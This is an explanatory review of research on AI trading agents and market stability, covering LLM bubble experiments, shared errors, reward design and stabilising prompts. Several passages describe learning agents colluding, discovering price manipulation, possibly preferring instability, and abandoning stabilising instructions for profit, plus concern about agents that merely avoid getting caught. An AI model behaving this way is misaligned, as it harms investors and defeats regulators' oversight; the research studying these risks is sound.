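With positive feedback, both models extrapolated trends, as people had done in the original experiment. If every agent forecasts the last price plus two thirds of the latest change, which is close to the average human tendency, a random shock that raises the price by 1 grows to almost 2 over the next three rounds before it fades. If the agents forecast no change in price, the same shock shrinks from the start. GPT-3.5 extrapolated more strongly than people and produced large, slow swings. GPT-4 soon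 settled a little above 60.

With negative feedback, neither model followed trends much. Prices fluctuated at first and then converged on 60, within 10 to 15 rounds for GPT-4 and after about 25 for GPT-3.5. This is the clearest evidence that the market matters as much as the model, because the same models with the same goal enlarged shocks in one setting and mostly damped them in the other.

Extrapolation is a reasonable strategy in the positive-feedback market, because an agent's forecast is accurate when it agrees with the others. If the other five agents are about to forecast 70, the price will be close to 70, and an agent that forecasts 60 will earn less. In Henning and colleagues' market, by contrast, an agent could profit by selling to anyone who paid much more than 14, whatever the other agents thought. Real assets fall somewhere between these two cases. A bond that matures next month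 has a well-defined value, whereas the value of a young technology company is much harder to determine.

One of the GPT-3.5 bubbles ended when an agent lowered its forecast by 2.5, even though its written reasoning still predicted a rise. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute this to the high randomness setting they had chosen. More consistent agents might have kept the bubble going longer.

### How independent agents can make the same mistake

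Both sets of market experiments found that language models' strategies varied less than people's. That could matter a great deal in a monoculture, a population of agents built on the same or very similar models, because agents that misread the same evidence in the same way move together even without watching one another.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, represent this by splitting each AI agent's error into a part that all agents share and a part of its own:

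estimate = true value + ρ × shared error + √(1 − ρ²) × own error.

The agents' errors are independent when ρ is 0 and identical when ρ is 1. When many agents trade, their individual errors largely cancel out, but the shared error remains.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that a hundred human traders value a share with a typical error of $10 each, and that their errors are independent. The typical error of their average is then only $1. Now replace them with a hundred AI agents whose typical error is $5, with ρ at 0.6. The typical error of their average is

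$5 × √(0.36 + 0.64/100) ≈ $3.

Each agent is twice as accurate as a human, but the agents as a group are three times as far off as a group of humans. None of the agents has followed anyone, so a test for herding would not detect the problem.

Hansen and Lee's main experiment could not have detected such a problem, because a computer drew each agent's signal separately. A variation that came close reversed the usual colours, so that red meant good news and green meant bad news, and explained this in the prompt. Claude 3.5 then got every decision wrong, buying on bad news and selling on good. Claude 3.7 had no difficulty. In a market full of Claude 3.5 agents, an unfamiliar way of presenting information could therefore have made them all trade in the wrong direction at once.

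A shared error moves prices, but in Meng and Chen's model it is amplified only if prices feed back into what the agents are trying to forecast, for example because developers retrain the agents on prices the agents have moved. The total effect then has the same form as in the earlier loop-gain model, 1/(1 − r), where r increases with the share of AI traders, the similarity of their errors and the strength of the feedback. Meng and Chen put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18% to 54% larger. These figures are rough, partly because Meng and Chen infer the feedback from how long prices stay away from estimates of fundamental value, and they acknowledge that slow learning by ordinary investors could also produce this pattern.

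Their evidence on actual portfolios comes from the quarterly filings of US investment managers with at least $500 million. On a scale from 0 (no common holdings) to 1 (identical portfolios), the average similarity between two managers was 0.089 from 2013 to late 2016 and 0.100 from then until the end of 2022. The overlap among managers' ten largest holdings rose from 38% to 52%. Similarity reached 0.131 in mid-2020, during the pandemic.

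Portfolios did become more alike, but it is unclear how much AI contributed. The "post-AI" period is everything after a chosen date. Index investing also grew in those years, and a few technology companies came to make up much more of the US market, so managers' largest holdings would probably have converged anyway. Meng and Chen try to isolate the effect of AI by using differences in how managers had invested before 2016, and they run checks for index investing and large companies, but they call their causal evidence only suggestive. The main sample also ends a month after the release of ChatGPT, so the results apply at most to an earlier generation of machine learning, not to language-model agents.

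Better forecasting could strengthen the tendency towards shared errors. Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, considers investors who all have the same public data and each have a private clue, such as a conversation with a company's supplier. The more an AI can infer from the public data, the less the clue adds to its forecast. In the simplest version of the model, an investor's response to the clue is

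weight of the clue in the forecast/(caution × remaining uncertainty).

A better AI lowers the weight an investor puts on the clue, but it also lowers uncertainty, which encourages larger trades. Shimao shows that under certain conditions the first effect is larger, so the investor trades less on the clue and prices reveal less private news. In a numerical example, the precision with which prices reveal that news falls from 2.47 to 2.26 when advanced AI enters the market, and to 2.07 once investors retrain their models on the new prices. Much of the further drop can come from investors who never bought the better AI but retrained their old models on prices that others had changed.

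The prices become more useful to people who cannot analyse the public data well, since they now reveal part of the AI's analysis. Shimao does not simulate a crash either, but if the AI's analysis contains a shared mistake, the price contains less private information to correct it.

Shimao also compared two actual language models, giving both the same company data, past market returns and a hypothetical private estimate of earnings. GPT-6.1 Sol adjusted its forecast about 6% less in response to the estimate than the older GPT-5.2 did. The difference is small and comes from only one pair of models, but it suggests a shift away from the behaviour in Hansen and Lee's experiment, where older models relied too heavily on their private signals.

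### Learning that instability pays

So far, the agents have amplified shocks by accident. In the speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) asked whether neural networks that might one day choose and carry out trades could also learn to amplify shocks because it is profitable. Hall described two imaginary traders, Val and Flo.

Val estimates what an asset is worth, buys when the price is lower and sells when it is higher. On most days this is countercyclical and makes prices more accurate. Hall worries that Val could lead to monoculture. Investors move their money to whatever performs best, so once the industry agrees on the best design, other approaches lose their funding. As more money pursues the same opportunities, each trade earns less, and traders borrow more to keep up their returns. A surprise then hits many similar positions bought largely with borrowed money, as it did when Long-Term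 Capital Management failed. Val also has loss limits, and when it reaches them it has to sell while prices are falling. Hall thinks new AI models may make markets more diverse and resilient at first, but less so later.

Flo tries to anticipate other traders. If an asset is already underpriced but Flo expects more selling, Flo sells, which pushes the price further below the asset's value. Hall adds that if Flo earns most when markets are unstable, training on profit could reinforce behaviour that makes shocks larger. Nobody would have asked for this behaviour, and it might stay hidden until a shock arrived.

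Hall presented this as a thought experiment and said it did not describe anything visible in markets at the time. Human traders can have the same incentive, which is one reason for rules against market abuse.

Flo's two habits require different things. To sell ahead of other sellers, an agent only needs to forecast them well. Economists have long known that this can be destabilising. In 1990, De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann published a model in which some investors buy after prices have risen and sell after they have fallen. Well-informed speculators who expect this buy early, which draws in the trend followers, and sell to them later at a higher price. Going along with the trend followers' mistake for a while is more profitable than betting against it, so the speculators do not hold prices at their fundamental value, as smart traders are usually thought to do. An agent that became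 better at predicting other investors could therefore make bubbles larger.

To learn to enlarge a shock, an agent must also learn that its own trades affect what happens next. It cannot learn this from a record of past prices, because its trades do not change those prices. It must train in a real market or a simulated one that responds to its trades, and it must receive credit for profits that arrive after the action that made them possible. The Q-learners in Anand and colleagues' fund could not have learned to enlarge a shock in this way, because their learning rule counts only the immediate payoff.

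The closest evidence concerns collusion. Hall cites a simulation by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which AI speculators learned to compete less with one another, although nobody had told them to cooperate. In some settings they earned almost as much as a full cartel. When there was little random trading, they learned strategies in which each one's restraint depended on how prices behaved. When there was a lot, they became too cautious to compete hard. Anand and colleagues liken this second result to the excessive redemptions in their own experiment, because in both cases the agents settled on behaviour that the theory of rational players would not predict. Caution made money for the speculators, however, while it lost money for the fund's investors.

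According to Hall, the collusion made prices less informative and the market less liquid. In a less liquid market, a given sale moves the price further, which tends to raise the loop gain. Agents that learn to collude can thus make a market more fragile even if they gain nothing from a crash. But this simulation shows only that agents learn restraint toward competitors, which is different from Flo's supposed preference for turmoil. A 2024 study by Yang, which Anand and colleagues mention, comes somewhat closer to showing such a preference. In that study, two Q-learning agents triggered attacks on a currency, which succeed only if enough speculators sell at the same time.

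There is therefore much less evidence for Flo than for shared errors. Dou, Goldstein and Ji's simulation does show that training agents on individual profit can produce harmful joint behaviour that no developer specified. Such training may also make agents prefer unstable markets, but that probably depends on how far ahead they plan and whether they are large enough to move prices.

### What decides the outcome

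These experiments disagree partly because their agents learn differently. A Q-learner learns only from the payoffs it has received, so a rare disaster can outweigh a long run of good results. Anand and colleagues confirmed this by making defaults less severe. When investors who stayed recovered 0.75 in a default instead of nothing, with the same average return, the Q-learners switched from redeeming to staying at a θ about 20 percentage points lower. The language models calculated the average from the prompt, and the risk of default did not affect them. It is unclear how a language model would behave if a firm trained it further on its own trading results. It might still be able to calculate averages, or it might start to overweight rare losses as a Q-learner does, which would be harmful in a market crash.

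An agent's goal also matters, but its effect depends on what the agent knows. Agents told to seek profit kept prices near 14 when they could compute the value of a share. In the Federal Reserve experiment, agents that sought profit began to herd only when they learned that herding was profitable. Hansen and Lee also changed the stated reward in that experiment, making the experimental currency worthless in one version and worth a million pounds a unit in another, but the agents traded much as before. Developers therefore cannot assume that a language model responds to incentives as a trader or a Q-learner does.

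Another complication is that most of the language models in these experiments date from 2023 to mid-2025, and their successors reason far better. Better reasoning would presumably prevent mistakes such as the confusion over colours and make bubbles less likely when traders can calculate an asset's value. But it would also help agents recognise when they would gain by following others or leaving a fund first, so it would not reduce the amplification that these incentives cause.

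None of the trading experiments with language models included debt. The agents could lose money, but no lender could call in a loan or raise margin requirements partway through. In the fire sales that Brunnermeier and Pedersen describe, traders sell because they have to, often knowing that the price is too low. Even an agent that never herds or panics and values every asset correctly would have to sell if its principal had borrowed too much.

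## Rewards that make learning agents count the effect on others

No reward can help a fund once its lender forces it to sell, but the reward does affect how much an agent buys, sells or borrows before then. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026), a learning agent rewarded only for its trading profit found ways to make money by manipulating the price, without being told how trades affect prices. This is more direct evidence for Hall's worry about Flo than the collusion experiments are, though manipulating a price is not the same as enlarging a crash.

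Developers can instead add the missing effects to the reward:

reward = (1 − a) × own profit + a × stability score,

where a is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that damping a shock costs the agent 2 and raises the score by 6. Damping then changes the reward by −2(1 − a) + 6a, which is positive only if a is above 0.25. In general, the threshold is the cost divided by the sum of cost and benefit.

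The value of a is hard to interpret without knowing the units of the score. If the same improvement counted as 60 points instead of 6, the threshold would fall to about 3%. The threshold also depends on whether the score is a sum or an average. If the 6 points come from a gain of 1 for each of six other agents, damping raises the average by only 1, and the agent damps only if a is above two thirds.

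Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, measured such thresholds in two games with seven learning agents. In Commons Harvest, agents collect apples that grow back more slowly the fewer are left in a patch, and never once the patch is empty. In Clean Up, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, which earns the cleaner nothing. Each agent kept a share s of its reward and divided the rest equally among the others:

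new reward = s × own reward + (1 − s) × average reward of the other six.

Willis and colleagues first trained the agents selfishly and then lowered s in steps. In Commons Harvest, the group reached its best result once s had fallen to about 0.29, where each agent valued its own apple 2.5 times as much as any one other agent's. The group then collected 540 apples on average, compared with 295 when agents valued their own apples three times as much as another agent's. In Clean Up, s had to fall to about 0.25. In the earlier notation, a had to be above 0.7 in both games, because the effect of each agent's help on the others counted only as an average. These thresholds are rough, since they rest on five training runs.

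Sharing rewards did not help in a third game, where agents could eat mushrooms that benefited only themselves or mushrooms that benefited everyone. The mushrooms that benefited everyone were the better choice even for a selfish agent, because eating a mushroom made more of its kind grow. Most of that benefit came much later, and agents trained in the usual way did not discover it. So agents can do badly as a group even when their interests don't conflict.

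### Finding one agent's share of the credit

Even with a high enough a, an agent still has to learn which of its actions raise the score. Suppose a hundred agents each damp at random half the time, and each one that damps raises a shared score by 1. The other 99 agents make the score vary by about 5 from round to round, which hides the effect of a single agent. After 200 rounds in which it damped and 200 in which it did not, the agent's estimate of its own effect would still typically be off by 0.5. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. It can produce "lazy" agents, which do nothing useful because they get the same reward from the others' work.

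Language models can make a similar mistake. In a cleaning game in *OpenSocialJax* (2026), agents that saw only their own apple rewards tended to attribute them to harvesting and overlook the cleaning that had made the apples grow. One wrote that it could "rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting". None of the frontier models tested fully solved either of the benchmark's two dilemmas.

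The standard solution is the difference reward. Let G be the collective score. Agent i receives

Dᵢ = G(what everyone did) − G(the same, except that agent i took a default action).

The default might be to do nothing. To see why this keeps the agent's incentive in line with the collective score, compare two actions, x and y. The subtracted term is the same for both, because it does not depend on what the agent actually did. Therefore

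Dᵢ(x) − Dᵢ(y) = G(x) − G(y),

and any action that raises the agent's reward raises the collective score by the same amount. In the example with a hundred agents, the others' contributions appear in both terms and cancel. Damping always earns 1 and not damping always earns 0, so the agent can learn the difference from two rounds instead of hundreds. (When the agents' effects do not simply add up, some noise remains.) But the agent is no more willing to pay for stability than before. If damping still costs it 2 and raises the score by 6, a must still be above 0.25.

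David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer introduced one form of this reward in 1999. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls it the "wonderful life utility" because it compares the world with one in which the agent never existed. Another version subtracts the average score over all the actions the agent might have taken, weighted by how likely each was. According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, this gives roughly the clearest signal of any difference reward. For choices that can take any value, such as the size of an order, *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) draws the default action at random from the agent's past actions.

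All these versions subtract the score from a situation that never occurred, so they need a counterfactual model to estimate it. *Counterfactual rewards promote collective transport using individually controlled swarm microrobots* (2024) could use a simple simulation, since it only had to predict where tiny robots would move during a single action. The score is harder to estimate in markets, because other traders react. In the earlier model with 20% damping agents, reactions multiply each price move by about 7. Deleting an agent's purchase from the record while leaving every other trade unchanged would therefore miss most of the purchase's benefit.

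Since 2018, researchers have often replaced repeated simulation with a critic, a neural network that learns to predict the team's total reward. The best-known method of this kind, COMA, uses the critic to estimate what that reward would have been if an agent had acted differently. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) described COMA as state of the art.

*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) tests whether such critics' estimates are correct. Eight simulated hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft fight a fire on a 64-by-64 grid of cells. The simulator can replay any step without one agent's firefighting, keeping the randomness in the fire's spread the same, which gives the exact difference reward for that step. The burn score measures damage as the average time that cells burned, up to a cap.

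| Reward during training | Burn score | Burn score under stricter water rules and looser fireline rules |
|---|---|---|
| Same team reward for everyone | 26.6% | 21.2% |
| Payment for work near the fire | 24.7% | 17.5% |
| Exact difference reward | 20.9% | 11.3% |
| Credit from a COMA-style critic | 27.0% | not reported |

The exact reward beat the shared one in all eight pairs of training runs. The critic's credit was no better than the shared reward, even though the four critics that Moghaddasi examined predicted the team's total reward well. The credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 42 times too large. An accurate critic can make this mistake because one action changes the total so little. Predicting a total of 100 to within 2 is accurate, but too imprecise to detect an agent's contribution of 0.1. The critic also has data only on what followed the action taken, not on what would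 have followed the other 19 actions.

The two replays had to use the same random events. When the events differed, the variance of the measured credit was 934 times larger, and almost half of the measurements wrongly showed that firefighting had made the fire worse. A market simulator can repeat the same news and random orders, but trading in a real market can't be rerun.

Difference rewards do not always help. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), several agents describe regions of a scan and another combines their text. A plain shared reward worked well enough that difference rewards were unnecessary. Removing one agent's text gave the combining agent an unusual input, so the measured difference partly reflected how well it handled that input. A simulated market could have the same problem if removing its only large buyer put the other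 agents in conditions that never occurred in training.

### Guilt, envy and influence

Another approach makes an agent's reward depend on how other agents are doing, without any score for the system as a whole. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a formula that economists had used to explain human behaviour:

reward = own earnings − α × (how far others are ahead, on average) − β × (how far others are behind, on average).

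The α term works like envy and the β term like guilt. Because agents receive rewards at different times, the comparison uses the sum of each agent's recent rewards.

Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in a river-cleaning game and an apple-harvesting game, both similar to those of Willis and colleagues. An agent could also fine another, which reduced its own reward by 1 and the other agent's by 50. Ordinary learners did badly in both games. When all five agents were averse to being ahead, two of them regularly cleaned the river and the group collected many more apples. In the harvesting game, one envious agent out of five was enough to preserve the apples, because it fined agents that took too many.

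The fines used up much of the group's gains. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α at 5 and β at 0.05. Suppose one agent has earned 10 and another 4. With these values, the poorer agent's reward is 4 − 5 × 6 = −26. If it fines the richer agent, the richer agent's earnings fall to −40 and its own fall to 3. The poorer agent's reward then rises to 3 − 0.05 × 43, or about 0.9, even though the pair's total earnings have fallen from 14 to −37.

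*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) found that this danger grows in a larger version of the harvest. Seven inequity-averse agents that could see one another's true rewards averaged a group total of −1,935, as they almost stopped harvesting or fined one another. True rewards also misled agents in Clean Up, where an agent that had just eaten an apple seemed far ahead of one that was cleaning, even though apples were about to grow for the cleaner.

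Mohamed and colleagues' alternative lets agents estimate one another's rewards without seeing them. Each agent learns to predict its own reward, then uses what it learned to estimate the others' rewards, including what they are likely to earn next, from what it observes of them. With this change, five inequity-averse agents each did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. The most productive group, whose agents valued one another's true rewards, collected 1,530 apples, about 14% more than the inequity-averse group. However, its poorest member earned nothing, and two agents did 96% of the cleaning.

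This is closer to the position of trading agents, which cannot see their rivals' profits. But Mohamed and colleagues still gave each agent the others' observations and actions during training, which competing firms would be unlikely to share. Inequity aversion failed again when agents could see only part of the map, because their predictions about the others' prospects became misleading. Agents that simply valued the others' gains continued to cooperate, as long as this preference was added to the learning update and not to the reward.

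Equality and stability are also different goals. In a boom, an agent that dislikes being behind has a reason to copy the funds that have borrowed and earned the most, and copying them is procyclical. An agent that dislikes being ahead would have less reason to copy them. None of these experiments involved a financial market, so this is a guess.

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) instead rewarded agents for affecting what others did. Each agent predicts how another would have behaved if the first had acted differently, and its reward grows with the difference between that prediction and the other's behaviour. In dilemmas of the same type as the cleaning and harvest games, these agents achieved higher collective reward than strong ordinary learners, which often failed to learn at all.

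One common measure of influence compares the probability p(b|x) that the other agent does b after action x with the overall probability p(b):

influence = sum over b of p(b|x) × ln[p(b|x)/p(b)].

If a trader's action changes the chance that another trader buys from 50% to either 80% or 20%, its influence is about 0.19. So an agent could earn this reward by calming a market or by starting a panic. *PIMAEX* (2025) adds a term that multiplies the influence by the other agent's reward, so that leading others into losses lowers the agent's own reward. This term would still not include losses to anyone the agent did not influence.

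### Agents that pay one another

Agents can also learn to reward others for behaviour that benefits them. In a game called Escape Room, a door opens only if enough agents pull a lever. Each agent that pulls it loses 1 point, and each agent at the open door gains 10. With two agents, one pull is enough. Neither will pull the lever without a reward, but if the agent at the door gives the other 2 points, the agent at the door ends up with 8 points and the other with 1.

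Learning to make such an offer is difficult because the payment brings no benefit until the other agent has learned to respond to it. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by having the paying agent calculate how a payment would change the other's learning. The other agent updates its behaviour using its own reward plus the payment. The payer then calculates how much it would earn from the updated behaviour and adjusts its payments to increase that amount. This requires an estimate of how the other agent learns, which is hard to get for a competitor's software.

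Payments also have an advantage over fines. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) points out that a reward adds to total welfare whenever the recipient gains more than the giver spends, while a fine makes both sides poorer if nobody receives the proceeds. But in a market with thousands of participants, a payment to a stabilising agent would benefit everyone, so each participant would prefer that someone else make it.

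### When the other agents change

An agent's estimates are based on how other agents behaved in the past. Those agents are also learning, so the estimates go out of date. This is called non-stationarity, and it is a problem because most learning methods treat the other agents as a fixed part of the environment.

A stabilising agent could in this way learn a strategy that fails in another market. Suppose it trains in the market of the earlier model, with damping agents making up 20% of trading. Price falls die out there, so the agent learns to buy early and wait. It then moves to a market where only 5% of trading damps shocks. The loop gain there is 1.2 − 1.7 × 0.05, or about 1.12, so a fall does not stop by itself, and the agent spends all its money on an asset that keeps getting cheaper.

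Selfish partners can also exploit a cooperative agent. When Willis and colleagues mixed restrained and greedy agents in Commons Harvest, the greedy ones always earned more, no matter how many of the others showed restraint. Hughes and colleagues' guilty agents were also easy to exploit and succeeded only when most of the group was like them. Training all the agents together on one shared score can hide this weakness, because none of them encounters a selfish partner. Developers can reduce the risk by including selfish agents in training, as *Agent Bazaar* (2026) did with a language model that ran a firm in a simulated market. This makes an agent harder to exploit, but it may also lead the agent to stop stabilising when too few others take part.

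### What to count as stability

The methods so far assume that developers already have a good score for stability. Several candidates are easy to measure, but each rewards something slightly different.

| Score | Useful behaviour it encourages | What else it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility (size of price changes) | Buying in falls and selling in rises | Resisting price changes that reflect real news |
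| Drawdown (largest fall from a peak) | Buying during a crash | Propping up prices; little immediate reason to resist a bubble |
| Number of bankruptcies | Avoiding trades that force others to sell | Keeping firms alive that ought to close |
| Market depth (orders waiting near the current price) | Offering to buy and sell in larger amounts | Offering most when markets are calm and it is cheap |
| Queue length in a network | Sending less during congestion | Leaving capacity unused |
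| Resource stock, such as fish | Leaving enough to regrow | Harvesting almost nothing |

A volatility score can favor a market whose price is wrong for longer. Suppose that bad news lowers a share's value from $100 to $90. In one market the price falls by $10 on the first day and stays there for the next nine. In another, agents slow the fall to $1 a day for ten days. Daily volatility, measured as the root-mean-square change, is about $3.16 in the first market and $1 in the second. The second market gets the better score, although its price is too high for nine days and everyone who buys during that time overpays. A better score would measure the distance between the price and the true value, but the true value is known only in a simulation.

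Bankruptcies are closer than market depth to what people care about, but they are so rare that an agent learns little from each day of training. Depth gives feedback every second, but on 6 May 2010 it had nearly vanished by the time it was needed, so a score based on depth should give most weight to stressed periods.

Developers can combine several measures into one score, as *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026) does for an apple-harvesting game with two agents. Its resilience score compares a disrupted run with an undisrupted one on how much each agent eats, how many apples are left, how unequal the shares are and how long agents go without food. It combines the four results with a harmonic mean, which is sensitive to the worst one. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary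 average of 0.7 but a harmonic mean of 0.3, so agents cannot make up for a collapse in one measure by doing well on the rest.

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues used this score to rank 500 recorded runs, then fitted a reward that would favour the higher-ranked ones. When agents received only this reward or a similar one, some saved the apples but hardly ate. Agents did better when the reward also included their own consumption. They ate the last apple in 13.2% of episodes and ate more in total than ordinary learners. In a larger version with four agents, they ate the last apple in 6 of 50 episodes, compared with 25 of 50 for ordinary learners. The reward that worked best relied on hand-chosen features of the game, such as the distance to the nearest apple, so it would not transfer directly to another environment.

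### Traders and market makers with a wider goal

Market makers are natural candidates for a stability term, since they earn money by always offering to buy and sell, but their usual reward leaves it out. In the work covered by *A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications* (2024), risk penalties apply to the market maker's own holdings or the variation in its own profit. *Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026) still uses a reward of this kind, the change in the market maker's wealth minus a penalty for the assets it holds. The penalty protects the firm, but it discourages buying when many others need to sell. The fast traders of May 2010 sold most of what they had just bought, much as traders with such a penalty would.

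Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and Balch (2021), in *Profit equitably*, came close to adding a stability term. The three researchers, from the bank JP Morgan, trained a market maker in a simulated stock exchange with the reward

trading profit + η × change in fairness.

Fairness here means that small investors get similar results regardless of when they trade. Each investor's result is the difference between the price they traded at and a later price. The fairness score is highest when all results fall in the same range and lowest when they are spread evenly over twelve ranges. Every five seconds, the market maker chose how far from the current price to place its orders and how many price levels to place them over.

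As η increased, the market maker learned to narrow the gap between its buying and selling prices and to place orders at more price levels. Investors' results also varied less, a form of lower volatility that the reward did not explicitly include. Before training the market maker, Dwarakanath and colleagues had tried a range of fixed settings and found that the fairer ones earned it less. Learning improved this trade-off, but they still suggest that exchanges and regulators consider paying market makers for such behaviour.

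The experiment did not include a crash, so it is unclear whether the market maker would have kept buying in one. Its fairness score also does not measure how good the results are, so the score would be perfect if all small investors lost about the same amount.

An agent can also learn to damp price moves without a stability term in its reward, if its training makes damping profitable. In *Once Burned, Twice Shy?*, Zhu, Vyetrenko and colleagues (2023) trained traders on profit alone in a simulated market with more than 550 simpler traders. The traders differed in the share of their training days that contained a bubble, from none to all, and each was then tested on 1,000 new days set up to produce bubbles. Those that had never seen a bubble bought when prices were rising and made bubbles larger. Bubbles were about 20% smaller and 26% shorter with a trader trained only on bubble days than with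 one that had seen none. The trader trained on bubble days also earned more, averaging a profit of 99% of its starting cash compared with 45% for the other, though profits varied enormously from day to day.

Betting against bubbles paid reliably in this market partly because Zhu and colleagues made the five traders whose orders drove each bubble stop trading 12,000 seconds into the simulated day, so no bubble could last long. In a real market, a trader who bets against a bubble may run out of money before it bursts. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that bubbles could return once the memory of the last one fades. Agents could lose that memory if their developers retrain them mainly on recent calm years.

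Researchers who reward a learning program for the stability of a whole financial system tend to make the program a regulator. In *Reinforcement Learning Policy Recommendation for Interbank Network Stability* (2022), a regulator learned when to steer banks towards offering low interest rates and when to steer them towards holding plenty of cash. In *Reinforcement Learning for Global-Local Control of Dynamic Networks*, Detering, Grell and Meyer-Brandis (2026) trained a regulator to decide how much capital to inject into a network of banks and which banks should receive it. A regulator has no trading profit to give up, so these programs do not have to choose between their principal's profit and the market's stability.

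## Instructing and training language models to steady a market

A trading firm that builds its agent on a language model can describe the behaviour it wants in the prompt, the text the model reads before each decision. Changing a prompt is simpler than creating a new reward, requires almost no work, and takes effect at once. Developers can also train the model to behave that way more reliably. Researchers have tried both methods, so far in small simulated markets.

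### Prompts that inflate or shrink a bubble

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, used almost the same market as Henning and colleagues, in which a share is always worth 14. This time the prompt included that value, so the agents did not have to work it out. Twenty agents each started with 100 units of cash and four shares, and traded for 20 rounds after three practice rounds. They could not borrow money or sell shares they did not own. In each round, every agent updated a plan and a list of lessons, forecast prices up to ten rounds ahead, and placed its orders.

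In the simplest sessions, all 20 agents ran on the same model, and fourteen models were tested this way. With DeepSeek V3, the price almost always stayed at 14. The root-mean-square gap was more than 10 with GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3.1 70B, but only a fraction of a unit with the newer Llama 3.3 70B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had gaps of about 4 and 5, although both had gaps of about 1 or less in Henning and colleagues' experiment. The asset was the same in both experiments, so the difference probably comes from details such as the wording of the prompts.

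The agents' forecasts followed recent prices. After a 10% price rise, agents expected about 3.5 percentage points more growth over the next two rounds than they otherwise would have, and 4.4 points more over the next ten. Yet the further a price rises above 14, the further it has to fall by the end. Agents also traded on their forecasts much more directly than human investors do. Ouyang and Sui think this is partly because a language model writes its forecast just before its order, and what it has just written influences what it writes next. So an instruction that changes the forecast should change the trade too.

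Following the trend could be reasonable. Each forecast within 2.5 units of the actual price earned a bonus of 5, and over a session the bonuses could add up to about 315, twice the value of an agent's starting portfolio. Agents therefore benefited from predicting what others would pay, even if that was too much. Many agents seem to have known that others were paying too much. Ouyang and Sui had a language model score the agents' notes, from 0 to 1, for twenty patterns of thought that economists associate with bubbles. When the price was above 14, the score for buying to resell at a higher price was about 0.2 higher than at other times.

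For each of the twenty patterns, Ouyang and Sui then wrote one prompt that encouraged it and one that discouraged it, and gave each prompt to every agent in the market. Without such a prompt, the average price was 16.96.

| Pattern | Average price if encouraged | Average price if discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Following price trends over news about value | 22.3 | 15.4 |
| Buying an overpriced share to resell it | 22.0 | 15.4 |
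| Believing that "this time is different" | 22.5 | 14.9 |
| Extrapolating past prices | 20.2 | 14.7 |
| Following the crowd | 17.1 | 16.5 |
| Weighing losses more heavily than gains | 14.1 | 16.8 |

(Ouyang and Sui describe some of these figures as scores for the patterns themselves, but those scores cannot exceed 1, so the figures are almost certainly prices.)

Discouraging extrapolation removed about three quarters of the overpricing, while encouraging agents to follow trends nearly tripled it. Of the twenty discouraging prompts, nine lowered the price by more than chance would easily explain, though two of them did so only barely. The prompt against following the crowd had no clear effect, though herding is the danger the Bank of England plans to test for.

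The average price came closest to 14 when a prompt made agents more biased by encouraging them to fear losses. This makes sense in a bubble, where fear keeps buyers away from an overpriced share, but in a crash the same fear could make agents sell. A stabilising prompt tested only in booms could therefore be procyclical when prices fall.

Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require "cognitive guardrails" in the prompts of commercial trading agents. Their experiment was an easy test of this idea, however, because every agent received the same instruction, and the instructions could direct agents back to a value they already knew. In a real market, nobody knows the correct value of a young technology company, so it can't be put in a prompt. Ouyang and Sui also acknowledge that many trading systems are not language models that work from a prompt.

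A regulator might reach only some of the agents in a market, and the rest could undo the effect. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) tested whether steady models stay steady when they share a market with different agents, though without using stabilising prompts. Their market resembled the positive-feedback market of del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, where high forecasts raise the price, and the asset was again worth 60. Some of the most advanced of the 15 models settled on 60 when the market contained only copies of themselves, but began to follow trends when they shared it with trend followers. Identical mixed markets sometimes stayed calm and sometimes produced repeated bubbles, even when only a minority of the agents ran on bubble-prone models.

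The steady models had a good reason to switch, because forecasts again earned the most when they matched those of the other models. Gemini 3 Flash seemed to reason about what the others expected, which raised its profits and made prices more volatile. An agent that followed an instruction to keep forecasting 60 would have earned less in every round of a bubble. More capable models are better at noticing such a loss, and it is unclear how long they would keep following the instruction if their principal also asked them to make a profit.

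### A rulebook as a constitution

A principal can delete an instruction from a prompt, but something a model has learned in training is harder to remove. In the speech about Val and Flo, Hall asked whether training could make an agent like Flo respect the rules against market abuse. Hall had in mind a method Anthropic published in 2022, in which the developer writes a set of principles, called a constitution, and has the model criticise its own answers against them. The developer then uses these criticisms to train the model. Regulators or trading venues could require a trading model's constitution to include their rulebook.

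Hall was only cautiously optimistic about this. A legal requirement might be unnecessary, because managers already answer for what their algorithms do and should be training them with the rules in mind. Firms would have to fit the rules to their own models and revise the training whenever a model's behaviour differed from what the regulator intended. They would also have to repeat the training, since later training can overwrite what a model has learned, and they would need tests that can distinguish an agent that values compliance from one that values "just not getting caught".

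Even if all this worked, it would solve only part of the problem. Rules against market abuse forbid an agent to manipulate prices, which is what Hall feared Flo would do, but they don't require anyone to buy when others are selling. They allow a fund to sell bonds because its lender wants the money back, and an agent to reduce its holdings after a loss. A trading model could therefore learn and obey every rule and still be procyclical.

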